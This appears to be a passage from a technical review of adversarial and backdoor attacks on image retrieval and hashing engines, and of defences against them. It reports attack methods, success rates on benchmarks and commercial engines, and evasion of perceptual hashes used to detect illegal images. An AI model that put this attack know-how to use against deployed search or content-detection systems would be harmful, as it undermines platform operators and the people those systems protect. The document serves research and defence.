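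An attacker can alter images in the database to plant a backdoor. The network works normally until a query contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then it returns pictures from a category the attacker chose. Gao, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack On Hash-based Image Retrieval Via Clean-label Data Poisoning*, described such an attack on deep hashing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *BadHash*, developed another, with triggers that are hard to see and differ from picture to picture.

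The BadHash attacker must supply just under 1% of the training pictures and later add the trigger to a query, but doesn't need to know the engine's network. On ImageNet with 64-bit codes, queries with the trigger had an average t-MAP of 86% to 89%, depending on the hashing method. Searches without the trigger worked about as well as before, so an operator who checked only the usual accuracy would probably miss the backdoor. The attack was less reliable on MS-COCO, where the average was 55% with one hashing method and 81% with the other.

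It is less clear whether the attacker must also control the labels. Hu, Zhang and colleagues say their altered pictures keep their correct labels, which would make them hard for a human checker to spot. But in describing their experiments, they say they added the pictures "with the target label". *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies BadHash as an attack that changes labels. If that is right, the attacker needs more access than Hu, Zhang and colleagues claim, and checking labels against pictures could expose the attack.

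Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the need for a trigger. Their attacker picks an ordinary picture in advance, and after training, anyone who searches with that unaltered picture gets results from the wrong category. The attacker needs to supply only 0.05% to 0.25% of the training pictures, with correct labels. This was 65 pictures in the ImageNet test and 100 in the CIFAR-10 test. The attacker also needs a sample of the engine's data to train a surrogate model. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could collect 10% or 20% of the data by querying the engine.

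An attack counted as successful if more than 30% of the first 40 results came from the attacker's category. When the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its parameters, 39% to 90% of attacks succeeded, compared with less than 2% without poisoning. Normal search accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

They also tested attackers who didn't know the engine's architecture and used four networks together as a surrogate. Success rates ranged from 16% to 88%, but the highest were against engines whose architecture was among those four. Against ResNet-34 and VGG-11, which were not, only 16% to 36% of attacks succeeded, and these rates are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve.

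An attacker can also alter the network itself instead of the training data. In *DarkHash*, Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who downloads a trained hashing network from a public site, adds a backdoor using unrelated pictures, and uploads the altered version for others to install. Across 120 combinations of collections, networks and settings, the average t-MAP for queries with the trigger exceeded 80%. The backdoor also survived several standard countermeasures, including further training and removing parts of the network. The attack works only if the operator installs the altered file, so operators can avoid it by training their own network or checking that a downloaded file is identical to the original developer's release.

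## How do attacks work when only the ranked results are visible?

Most of the attacks described so far need access to the engine's network or a similar one. An outsider usually has only the search page, which shows the results in order but often without similarity scores. The outsider must then either build the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the engine, or search repeatedly and observe how the results change.

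### Perturbations from another network

Li, Ji and colleagues also measured how well their universal perturbation transfers between engines. They computed a version for each combination of network and pooling method, then tested each version on every engine. The table shows the share of the original score that the perturbation removed, averaged over the pooling methods. Where the perturbation was computed on the same network that the engine used, the average includes only cases with different pooling methods.

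| Perturbation computed on | AlexNet engine | VGG-16 engine | ResNet-101 engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 15% | 63% | 19% |
| ResNet-101 | 15% | 22% | 63% |

The individual drops ranged from 35% to 68% when only the pooling differed, and from 8% to 24% when the networks differed. Not knowing the pooling method therefore weakens the attack only a little. On ResNet-101, the perturbation built for GeM pooling even caused a larger drop in the max-pooling engine (67.9%) than the one built for max pooling (62.6%).

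An unknown network is a much bigger obstacle, but these figures understate what an untargeted attacker can do, because one pattern had to work for every picture within a fixed perturbation limit. PIRE, which perturbs each picture separately and more visibly, remained almost as effective when transferred from VGG to a ResNet engine.

### Training a surrogate on the engine's rankings

An attacker can make a surrogate more like the engine by training it on the engine's own results. Li, Ji and colleagues call this rank distillation and do it in two stages:

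1. Collect the engine's rankings for a set of queries and cut each ranking into blocks. Take one picture from each block and train the surrogate to put these pictures in the same order.
2. Continue the training with only the first k results of each ranking, using smaller steps and a smaller margin.

Suppose the engine ranked picture m above picture n for query q. The loss for this pair is

λ_m · max(0, β + d(q,m) − d(q,n)),

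where d is the distance between the surrogate's descriptors. The loss is zero once the surrogate also places m closer than n, by at least the margin β. Without the margin, the surrogate could reach zero by giving every picture the same descriptor. The weight λ_m is larger for pictures near the top of the list.

The attacker then computes the universal perturbation on the surrogate and uses it against the engine. The next table shows what share of their score two engines with GeM pooling lost to it. In every row, the surrogate has the same architecture as the engine.

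| Network used to compute the perturbation | AlexNet engine | VGG-16 engine |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Distilled from the rankings | 39.7% | 44.7% |
| The engine's own network | 56.9% | 63.7% |

Distillation achieved about 70% of the white-box damage on both engines. The first row shows that knowing the architecture helps very little without suitable parameters. The ImageNet network does fairly well because the researchers built both engines by fine-tuning ImageNet-trained networks on landmarks. An engine trained from scratch might be harder to attack this way.

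The method assumes the attacker knows the architecture. Li, Ji and colleagues suspect distillation into a different architecture may not work, but they didn't test this. The first stage also needs results from far down the ranking, which an outsider can't get from an engine that shows only its top results.

### Aiming at a category in an unknown hashing network

Making a search return a chosen result is harder than making it drop the original ones, which is why the flower-and-tower attack failed on an unseen network. Xiao and Wang found the same problem in hashing. Their engines return only pictures whose hash codes lie within 5 bits of the query's code. When they computed perturbations on ResNet-152 and tried them on ResNet-50, fewer than 1% of targeted attacks succeeded, compared with about 10% for ordinary classifiers.

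A classifier gives every picture some label, but searching with most hash codes returns no pictures. With 48-bit codes, for example, only about one code in 146 million lies within 5 bits of any given code. If a perturbation slightly misses the target on the unknown network, the search will therefore usually return nothing.

Some pairs of pictures are easier to attack than others. Xiao and Wang call a pair of pictures vulnerable if their codes are already 6 to 18 bits apart in the attacker's own network. After the attack, perturbed pictures from vulnerable pairs averaged about 16 bits from their targets in the unknown network, compared with 25 bits for other pairs.

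This mainly helps attackers who don't care which category they reach, such as an advertiser who wants a picture to appear in as many searches as possible. In one example, the easiest category for a drinks advertisement to reach was "lotion", probably because most pictures of lotion contain bottles.

Xiao and Wang also look for perturbations that keep working when they add random noise to the picture. They reason that such a picture lies well inside a large region leading to the target, so another network's region for the same target is more likely to include it. Their attack, called noise-induced adversarial generation, minimises

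D(x′, x_t) + λ · (average of D(x′ + r, x_t) − 5),

where D is a smooth version of the Hamming distance, x′ is the perturbed picture, x_t is the target and r is random noise. The attack raises the weight λ for as long as the noisy copies are, on average, more than 5 bits from the target. A handful of noisy copies is enough to estimate the average. Xiao and Wang repeat the attack at several noise levels and keep the picture that tolerates the most noise.

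The tests covered every pairing of six networks, and an attack counted as successful if it retrieved at least ten pictures from the target category. For vulnerable pairs, the average success rate on an unknown network rose from 11.1% with PGD to 16.9%. For other pairs, it rose from 0.5% to 1.8%. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the limit in many attacks on hash codes, so people would notice them more easily.

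Noise tolerance only weakly predicts transfer. One older attack, which combines momentum with random changes to the picture at every step, withstood the strongest noise 70.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for PGD. Yet its success rate on unknown networks was 11.6% for vulnerable pairs, barely above PGD's 11.1%.

Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, make targeted attacks on unknown hashing networks by adding adversarial perturbations while a diffusion model removes noise from the image. They report that these attacks transfer well and get better black-box results than earlier targeted attacks.

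In the supplementary material to their paper, Xiao and Wang (2021) adapted an attack on classifiers that needs a probability for each class. They used a second network to label the images the search engine returned, and treated each category's share of the results as its probability. The untargeted version succeeded in more than 98% of cases, but the targeted version succeeded in less than 1%.

The targeted attack gets stuck when the query's hash code enters an empty region, because the engine then returns nothing and the attacker can't tell whether the next change helps. Empty regions also inflated the untargeted success rate, because a query that retrieved nothing counted as a success.

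### Measuring progress from a list of pictures

An engine that always returns its closest pictures, however far away they are, gives the attacker more information. But a very small change to the query usually leaves the list unchanged, so the attacker doesn't learn whether the descriptor moved in a useful direction. The results also have no labels, so the attacker can't tell how many are still correct.

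Li, Li and colleagues (2021) have no labels to work with in *QAIR* (query-efficient attack against image retrieval), so they treat the first K results for the unaltered picture as correct. The attack succeeds when none of those results appears among the first K for the perturbed picture.

The attacker could count how many of the old results remain, but the count often stays the same from one attempt to the next. QAIR also takes their places into account. It gives place i the weight

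w_i = (2^(K−i) − 1) / Σ (2^(K−j) − 1), where the sum covers all K places.

With K = 4, the numerators are 7, 3, 1 and 0, so the weights are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. For each old result still in the list, the attacker multiplies the weights of its old and new places, then adds up these products to get the loss. The table shows the loss when only the old second result remains.

| New place of the old second result | Old results remaining | QAIR loss |
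|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/11 × 7/11 = 0.174 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/11 × 3/11 = 0.074 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/11 × 1/11 = 0.025 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/11 × 0 = 0 |

A change that pushes this picture from first place to third brings the attacker closer to success. The loss reflects this progress by falling to a seventh of its previous value, while a plain count stays at 1.

The last row shows a small flaw in the loss. The last place has no weight, so the loss can reach zero while an old result is still in the list. The old fourth result would add nothing even if it rose to first place.

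In the main experiments, K was 16. Each weight near the top is about half the one before it, so the first five places carry about 97% of the total weight. The loss therefore depends mostly on the first few results.

### Finding a useful direction

The attacker still has to decide which pixels to change. QAIR tries a step of size σ in some direction u, which contains one number for each pixel value, and estimates the gradient of the loss L as

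g = (L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ · u.

The attacker moves the picture along u if the loss fell, and the opposite way if it rose. Each step takes two searches, one for x and one for x + σu. When the loss has not changed since the previous step, QAIR doubles σ so that the next trial is more likely to change the ranking.

Random directions are very inefficient, because with so many pixel values they are almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient. QAIR therefore takes its directions from a surrogate, which the attacker trains as follows:

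1. Submit any picture and collect 1,000 results.
2. Choose ten results, spread evenly through the list, and submit each of them.
3. Choose ten results from each new list in the same way, which adds 100 searches, and repeat this once more, which adds 1,000.
4. Train the surrogate to reproduce the order of the pictures in all these lists.

This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 searches. Unlike rank distillation, it doesn't require the attacker to know the architecture, and the attacker has to supply only the first picture. But the engine must return 1,000 results per search.

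During the attack, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to push the picture away from a weighted average of the original results' descriptors. The direction of this push becomes u, and the attacker uses the engine's response to decide whether to follow it. This lets the attacker correct for the surrogate's errors, which isn't possible with transfer alone.

The surrogate's architecture makes some difference. In the main bird test, where the engine used a network called BN-Inception, the attack's success rate ranged from 54% with a VGG-16 surrogate to 73% with DenseNet-121.

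### What QAIR achieved with 200 searches

Li, Li and colleagues tested QAIR on CUB-200 (photographs of birds), Stanford Online Products and In-Shop (photographs of clothes). No pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 steps. They compared QAIR, limited to 200 searches per picture, with three decision-based attacks limited to 10,000. Decision-based attacks use only whether an attempt succeeded or failed.

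| Attack | Average searches, birds | Success, birds | Success, products | Success, clothes | Recall@1 after attack, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAttack | 9,708 | 4% | 28.8% | 94.8% | 0.08 |
| Sign-Opt | 8,833 | 0% | 37.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| HopSkipJump | 10,000 | 0% | 42.0% | 47.2% | 0.13 |
| QAIR | 93 | 69% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 0.16 |

The older attacks are better at changing the results than this comparison suggests. They start from a very different picture, which already retrieves the wrong results, and gradually make it look more like the original. After 10,000 searches, most of their pictures still differed from the original by more than the budget allowed, so they counted as failures. On birds, they lowered Recall@1 from 0.61 to below QAIR's level, but with larger perturbations.

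A looser budget would help the other attacks, but QAIR still had the highest success rate when Li, Li and colleagues varied the budget on the bird photographs. On clothes, OptAttack succeeded slightly more often than QAIR but used 86 times as many searches (3,017 against 35).

QAIR's averages leave out the 1,111 searches used to train the surrogate. These add about 11 searches per picture when spread over the 100 bird pictures in the test. An attacker targeting only one picture would need about 1,200 searches in total.

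The next table shows how much each part of QAIR contributes to its success rate.

| Source of directions | Loss | Birds | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain count | 1% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Network trained on ImageNet | Plain count | 32% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Surrogate trained on the rankings | Plain count | 37% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Surrogate trained on the rankings | QAIR loss | 69% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

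Using any surrogate makes a large difference, but the 1,111 searches add only 2 to 6 percentage points over a network that anyone can download. The QAIR loss adds 32 points on birds and about 7 on the other two collections.

Feedback from the engine also helps the attacker less than one would expect from the success rates. In a comparison on bird images, an attack that relied only on transfer lowered Recall@1 to 0.20, while QAIR lowered it to 0.16. The transfer attack was slightly better on Recall@32, lowering it to 0.75 compared with 0.76 for QAIR.

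Extra searches barely help. Raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 increased the success rate on birds from 69% to 73%. Li, Li and colleagues think this is because the surrogate stays the same throughout the attack, so if its directions don't work on a particular picture, trying more of them is unlikely to help.

An attack can also succeed by QAIR's definition and still leave the user with good results, because other photographs of the same species may replace the original first 16. After the attack, 56% of the bird queries still had at least one picture of the right species in the first 16 places. Since 69% of the attacks succeeded, at least a quarter of all the queries must have been successful attacks that still returned the right species.

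### Rearranging the visible results

In *DAIR*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) pursue the same goal as QAIR, also without access to the engine's parameters. They replace the yes-or-no outcome with a smoothed measure of success and use a surrogate model to choose which perturbations to try. They report that the attack needs several hundred searches on commercial engines.

*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a less conspicuous attack, which keeps the same products near the top of the results but changes their order. If a search returns products A, B, C, D and E, the attacker might want the order A, E, D, C, B. A shopper would see nothing odd, but products that appear earlier tend to get more clicks.

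| Attack | What the attacker uses | Goal | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAIR | The first 16 results in order, plus long lists to train a surrogate | Remove all 16 original results | Up to 200 per picture, plus 1,111 once |
| DAIR | The returned results and a surrogate | Remove all the original top results | Several hundred on commercial engines |
| Relative order | The visible results in order | Put chosen results in a chosen order | Up to 1,000 per picture in the benchmark tests |

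An attacker who has the engine's network can write the desired order as a set of inequalities and use PGD, as in Zhou and colleagues' earlier attacks. Without the network, the attacker scores the visible list. Each pair of chosen pictures scores +1 if it is in the desired order and −1 if it is in the wrong order or either picture is missing. The average of these scores is the short-range ranking correlation.

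Five pictures form ten pairs. If all five are visible and eight pairs are in the desired order, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If one picture disappears from the list, its four pairs each count as −1, so the score can't exceed (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. This gives the attacker a strong reason to keep every picture visible.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of maximising this score. One of the best was natural evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the current picture and uses their scores to estimate a gradient. For the product photographs, they searched only for coarse perturbations of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduced the number of values to choose to 3,072. The score was noticeably lower without this restriction.

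The next table shows how well the method put the top five products into a randomly chosen order, measured by the share of pairs that match that order. Pairs with a missing picture count as wrong. Before the attack, the expected share is 50%.

| Visible results | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking | 63% | 64% | 66% | 68% |
| First 50 | 62% | 64% | 62% | 58% |
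| First 5 | 59% | 57% | 54% | 52% |

Allowing larger changes helps an attacker who can see the whole ranking but hinders the attack when the visible list is short. With changes of up to 16 steps, the five products fell to about place 1,280 on average, so most would no longer appear on the page, whereas they stayed around fourth place on average with changes of up to 2 steps.

On these photographs, the attack works better when the attacker knows the network. With a budget of 4 steps, the white-box attack put 72% of the pairs in the desired order while keeping the products near the top, compared with 64% for the black-box attack with 50 visible results. On Fashion-MNIST, both attacks reached about 71%.

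Some rankings are impossible to produce, even for an attacker who knows the network. If the descriptors of three pictures lie on a straight line, the middle one can never be the furthest from the query, so no perturbation of the query can put it last. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure how many pairs of pictures are in the desired order instead of requiring the whole order to be right.

The attacker also gains little from a sophisticated search method. With 50 visible results and a budget of 4 steps, trying 1,000 independent random perturbations and keeping the best one put 61% of the product pairs in the desired order, 3 points less than natural evolution strategies. Random noise rarely removes the correct matches from a list, but it can swap neighbouring results, and an attacker who can query the system 1,000 times can pick the swaps he wants.

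## What have tests on deployed search engines shown?

Researchers have also tried these attacks on Google Images, Bing, Yandex, TinEye (a service that finds copies of a picture on the web) and the Chinese retailer JD.com's image search. In each test they altered the query, so the results provide no direct evidence about sellers who perturb the product photos in a database.

An attack's success is harder to define on a commercial engine. In Oxford5k, people have marked the correct matches for every query, so researchers can compute mAP. Nobody has done this for the billions of pictures in a web search engine. Most field tests therefore count how many results change after the attack.

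### Google Images

Li, Ji and colleagues added their universal perturbation to 100 photographs drawn at random from the Oxford and Paris landmark collections, then searched Google Images with the original and perturbed versions. The searches with perturbed photographs missed 62.85% of the results found with the originals. The keywords Google suggested for a picture could also change, in one example from "monochrome" to "tree".

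The researchers report no control for this figure. They could have added random noise of the same size, or searched twice with the unaltered photographs to see how much the results change on their own. Results can change between two searches if the operator adds pictures or updates the ranking.

Suppose a share c of the results would have changed anyway, and the perturbation independently removes a share a of the rest. The share of results missing is then

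1 − (1 − c)(1 − a).

If churn removed 20% of the results, a total of 62.85% means that the perturbation removed 54% of the rest. If churn removed 40%, the perturbation removed only 38% of the rest.

Other correct photographs may also have replaced the missing ones, which would count as a loss in the Google test but would not lower mAP. The higher figure therefore does not show that Google's engine was more fragile than the benchmark engines, which lost only 8% to 24% of their score to perturbations from a different network.

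### Bing

QAIR, the attack that uses changes in the ranked results, had a 98% success rate on Bing Visual Search. Li, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, and it needed only 33 searches per photograph on average. They chose Bing because it was the only engine they could query automatically. Their surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so they didn't need the 1,111 extra searches they had used to train surrogates for the benchmarks.

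On Bing, the attack had to replace all of the first 100 results, up from 16 in the benchmark tests, because Li, Li and colleagues expected Bing to hold thousands of pictures similar to each query. They also doubled the perturbation budget to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 steps. The 98% is therefore not directly comparable with the 69% to 92% on the benchmarks.

Even 100 results may be too few. Suppose Bing holds 5,000 photographs of golden retrievers that all match a query about equally well, and a perturbation shuffles them at random. On average, only two of the original first 100 would remain in the first 100, and in about 13% of cases none would. With 50,000 such photographs, all of the first 100 would be replaced in about 82% of cases, yet the user would still see only golden retrievers. Real engines don't shuffle results this thoroughly, but the example shows how a larger collection can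 make the same test easier to pass.

Li, Li and colleagues show examples in which the attack replaced all the top results but the new ones were still relevant to the query. They list this as a limitation but don't say how many of the successful attacks it affects, so the share of attacks that would have spoiled a user's search could be well below 98%.

Some attackers can succeed even when a search returns relevant results. Li, Li and colleagues give the example of a platform that protects graphic designs by searching for existing copies. Someone who submits a perturbed copy of a protected design only needs to keep the original out of the top results, even if similar designs still appear there. The Bing test measures this kind of evasion much better than it measures whether a search has become useless.

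### Reordering the results

Zhou and colleagues tried their relative order attack on JD SnapShop, JD.com's image search. In one example, they searched with a picture of traditional Chinese clothing and got the first five products, A to E, into the order A, E, D, C, B. The attack took 200 searches and about three minutes, and changed each pixel value in the picture by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Product B's similarity score fell from 0.634 to 0.572, while E's rose from 0.570 to 0.590.

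A broader test used random product photographs and random target orders on both JD and Bing, with at most 100 searches per attack. The table shows the average share of pairs that ended up in the desired order, which would be 50% without an attack. Pairs with a product missing from the first 50 results again count as wrong.

| Engine | Largest change (of 255) | Products to reorder | Attacks | Pairs in the desired order |
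|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD | 1 | 10 | 200 | 59% |
| JD | 1 | 25 | 153 | 52% |
| Bing | 8 | 5 | 105 | 73% |
| Bing | 8 | 10 | 95 | 58% |
| Bing | 8 | 25 | 93 | 50% |

On Bing, the attack clearly affected the order of five results but not the order of 25. In individual attacks on five results, between 30% and 100% of pairs ended up in the desired order. Very small changes also affected Bing's results less than JD's, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because the engines prepare pictures differently.

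This test has an advantage over the Google and Bing tests of missing results because the attacker set the target in advance, and churn is unlikely to move five products into one particular order. Churn can still make the attack look more effective than it is if the attacker keeps the best of many attempts, since some chance orders will be closer to the target than others. Repeating the search with the finished picture would show whether the new order lasts.

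Zhou and colleagues report that their attack can't reorder results that have the same similarity score. When they searched JD with a picture of a machine learning textbook, the results in places 22 to 50 were all tied.

JD's results also contained many near-duplicates, because different sellers use the same product photo. The copies had different similarity scores and weren't next to each other in the list, so the engine may have used more than the photo, such as text or a product's other pictures. Near-duplicates complicate any count of missing results. If a tester identifies results by product number or web address, replacing one seller's listing with another's counts as a change, even though the shopper sees the same photo.

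### How much would noise have changed?

Before choosing a perturbation budget for JD, Zhou and colleagues ran 50 attacks with random perturbations at each of several sizes. The next table shows what usually happened to the products that originally ranked in the top five.

| Largest change (of 255) | Effect on the first five products |
|---|---|
| 1 | The top product seldom moved and the others moved slightly |
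| 2 | Nearly all stayed in the first 50, in a clearly different order |
| 4 | One to three stayed in the first 50 |
| 8 | One at most stayed in the first 50 |
| 16 | Almost all disappeared from the first 50 |

These perturbations came from a random search that penalised missing products, yet at 16 steps almost all of the products disappeared. An attacker could therefore have replaced the top results on JD without knowing anything about the engine's network or which direction to move the descriptor. A test that counts missing results would have recorded this as a success.

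This seems to contradict the benchmark experiments, in which random noise barely lowered the mAP. One reason is that mAP doesn't change when one correct result replaces another. Zhou and colleagues also again used coarse 32 by 32 perturbations, which survive shrinking better than noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

It is uncertain whether noise would have done as much on Bing. In at least half of the attacks on five results there, eight or more of the ten pairs were in the desired order. A score that high is impossible if any of the five products is missing from the first 50 results, so all five must have stayed there. A perturbation of up to 8 steps therefore doesn't always push Bing's top results out of the first 50, at least when the attacker is trying to keep them in. QAIR allowed perturbations three times as large, and Li, Li and colleagues don't report what noise of that size would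 have done.

A QAIR attack also continues until the old results are gone, so it has many chances to succeed by luck. If each search had an independent 3% chance of returning 100 new results, 63% of attacks would succeed within 33 searches and nearly all within the limit of 200. The true effect would be smaller because successive searches use similar pictures and aren't independent. A fair control would give random noise the same number of attempts.

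### When people check the results

Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, altered 50 photographs of faces that were already on many websites and searched for them on four engines. They checked up to 50 results per search by hand, 2,578 in total, to see whether each showed the same photograph. The table gives the number of photographs for which at least one of the first ten results was a genuine match.

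| Engine | Original photographs | Altered photographs | Matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Google | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Bing | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Yandex | 43 | 29 | 14 |

Hao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for their attack on both TinEye and Bing. But Bing also failed to find 33 of the 50 unaltered photographs, so the attack can account for at most 17 of its failures. TinEye found all 50 unaltered photographs, so the attack had a much larger effect there.

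Yandex, by contrast, still found more than half of the altered photographs, but it returned many times as many results as it had for the originals, and 90% of them were irrelevant, up from 21%. A user might have to look through a lot of unrelated pictures to find a match.

How well Google appears to resist the attack also depends on how much distortion the tester considers acceptable. In a first trial with weaker changes to five photographs, Google's first ten results still included a genuine match for at least four of them, whichever version of the attack the researchers used. The researchers then made the changes stronger for the main test.

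Hao and colleagues altered images to fool a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. They had no access to the engines' internals, so they couldn't tell from the test which part of an engine failed.

Their test is small and covers only faces, but it is the best evidence that an altered query can hide genuine matches on a commercial engine. This could matter to people who use image search to check the news. In one example, someone had cropped a video frame of an election worker to support a false claim of fraud in the 2020 US election. Google returned 160 results for the cropped picture, including a newspaper report that explained the scene, but none for a strongly altered version.

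### Perceptual hashes under realistic limits

Platforms also use perceptual hashes to recognise known illegal pictures, and studies disagree about how well these hashes resist attack. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) found five common ones "highly vulnerable" to small modifications. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), by Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, concluded that three deployed hashes are robust. It limited the attacker's queries and the distortion of the picture, and required a change in the hash large enough to matter in practice. In tests on 100 photographs, no attack gave a picture a hash close enough to a chosen one. Attacks that only had to change the hash succeeded at most 1% of the time against Meta's PDQ, but up to 28% of the time against Apple's NeuralHash and 92% against Microsoft's PhotoDNA.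 PDQ looks much safer under these realistic limits than in earlier work, where one attack succeeded 73% of the time with up to 8 million queries, compared with about 5,000 here. The PhotoDNA figure doesn't support the conclusion that all three hashes are robust.

### How long the figures remain valid

Query limits also restrict attacks on search engines. JD allowed free users 500 searches a day, enough for two attacks of 200 searches each but far too few for the older methods that needed thousands per picture. An operator could lower such a limit at any time, and a success rate measured under the old limit would no longer apply.

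Engines also change for reasons other than stopping attacks. Li, Li and colleagues warn that Bing updates its engine often, so some of their perturbed pictures may stop working after a few days. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about JD, where sellers withdraw products and the platform updates its ranking. If an operator replaces the network, a perturbation made for the old one works only if it transfers to the new one. But an attacker who can still search the engine can make another, so an update may stop a particular picture from working without making the engine more robust.

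The search engine tests date from 2021 or earlier, so their success rates can't be applied to an engine running in 2026 without testing its current network. Such a test would be more informative if it also included repeated searches with the original pictures, searches with noise of the same size and coarseness as the attack's changes, and human judgments of whether the new results are still relevant.

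## Which defences work for image-only retrieval?

Replacing an engine's network stops only old perturbations, whereas adversarial training tries to make every perturbation less harmful. During training, the operator keeps perturbing the training pictures and adjusts the network to process the perturbed versions correctly. For classifiers, Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested optimisations:

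min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(x′, y, θ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x′ for any version of a training picture within the perturbation budget, and y for the picture's label. The inner step finds the most harmful perturbation, and the outer step changes the parameters to reduce the harm.

### What should a perturbed picture's code be?

Both steps need the label y, which defines the output that the perturbation should change and that training should restore. A hashing network instead learns from pairs of pictures that should have similar or different codes, so nothing specifies which code a perturbed photograph of a dog should have.

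*Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing* (2021) introduced a defence that later papers call ATRDH. It perturbed each training picture towards a randomly chosen label, then trained the network to give the perturbed picture a code close to the original's. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, point out that a perturbation aimed at a random label may be far from the most harmful one, and that the training does too little to keep different kinds of picture apart.

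Their own method, center-guided adversarial training, gives each training picture a centre code to stand for its meaning. This is the code with the smallest total distance to the codes of related pictures, minus the total distance to the codes of unrelated ones. A formula gives it directly:

b* = sign( Σ w_i b_i − Σ w_j b_j ).

The first sum covers the related pictures and the second covers the unrelated ones. Each of the N_p related pictures has weight N/N_p and each of the N_n unrelated pictures has weight N/N_n, where N is the total number of pictures, so both groups count equally whatever their size. The formula works for the same reason as the majority vote behind the anchor code.

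Suppose three related pictures have +1, +1 and −1 at some position, and three unrelated pictures all have +1. Each weight is 6/3 = 2, so the sum is 2 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −4, and the centre code has −1 there. A vote among the related pictures alone would give +1, which wouldn't separate the two groups.

The centre code replaces the missing label in both optimisations:

min over θ of [ L_hash(x) + λ · max over x′ of ( −(1/K) b*·f(x′) ) ].

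L_hash is the hashing method's usual loss on unaltered pictures, and λ sets how much the perturbed ones count. The term in brackets is −1 when the perturbed picture's K outputs all match the centre code and +1 when they are all opposite. For each batch of pictures, Wang and colleagues:

1. compute the centre codes from the current codes of the training pictures,
2. perturb each picture with seven PGD steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255,
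3. update the network to reduce the whole loss,
4. recompute the codes of the pictures in the batch, because the network has changed.

The method still needs labels or some other record of which training pictures are related, so an operator with a large unlabelled collection would first have to find a substitute for labels.

*Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (SAAT) uses the same formula but calls the result a mainstay code. It gives more weight to pictures that share more labels and adds a small penalty when a perturbed picture's outputs are far from +1 or −1.

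### What hashing networks gain and lose

The next table shows mAP in percent for 32-bit codes. HAG is the untargeted attack that pushes a query away from its original code. The centre-code attack uses 100 PGD steps on the defended network to push the query away from its centre code.

| Collection | Training | Unaltered queries | HAG | Centre-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | Ordinary | 84.00 | 26.72 | 17.04 |
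| FLICKR-25K | ATRDH | 76.65 | 38.24 | 27.96 |
| FLICKR-25K | CgAT | 77.12 | 49.91 | 37.89 |
| NUS-WIDE | Ordinary | 82.20 | 17.18 | 9.93 |
| NUS-WIDE | ATRDH | 70.38 | 47.17 | 30.83 |
| NUS-WIDE | CgAT | 72.05 | 64.62 | 54.36 |
| MS-COCO | Ordinary | 60.50 | 9.22 | 8.87 |
| MS-COCO | ATRDH | 48.04 | 29.18 | 22.57 |
| MS-COCO | CgAT | 54.13 | 47.40 | 34.15 |

CgAT helps on all three collections, but the size of the benefit depends on the attack. Scores are 10 to 13 points lower under the centre-code attack than under HAG. The centre-code attack also uses more knowledge of the defence, because it targets the code that the training tried to protect, so its column is the better measure of how well CgAT works.

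ATRDH can give no protection with some hashing methods, such as CSQ, which assigns codes to the labels in advance and trains each picture's code towards them. On NUS-WIDE, CSQ's mAP under the HAG attack was 19.91% without a defence, 18.34% with ATRDH and 46.30% with CgAT.

SAAT's tests used a different hashing method and a smaller network, so its scores aren't directly comparable with CgAT's. The next table gives averages over four code lengths under SAAT's own attack, which also pushes the query away from its centre code.

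| Collection | Training | Unaltered queries | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | Ordinary | 82.0% | 14.7% |
| FLICKR-25K | ATRDH | 72.0% | 32.9% |
| FLICKR-25K | SAAT | 72.8% | 39.6% |
| NUS-WIDE | Ordinary | 77.5% | 11.9% |
| NUS-WIDE | ATRDH | 66.1% | 38.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | SAAT | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| MS-COCO | Ordinary | 56.8% | 10.8% |
| MS-COCO | ATRDH | 50.6% | 23.3% |
| MS-COCO | SAAT | 49.6% | 32.0% |

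On NUS-WIDE, SAAT lowers the score on unaltered queries by 16.7 points, although the SAAT paper describes the loss on such queries as slight. It raises the score on attacked queries by 38.4 points, so it improves the average score only if more than 16.7/(16.7 + 38.4), or about 30%, of queries are attacked. The same calculation gives thresholds of 25% to 27% for SAAT on the other two collections, and 19% to 25% for CgAT in the 32-bit tests.

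Few search engines face that many attacks. But an average is a poor guide when one successful attack does serious harm, as in face search at a border, where an operator may accept worse results for everyone.

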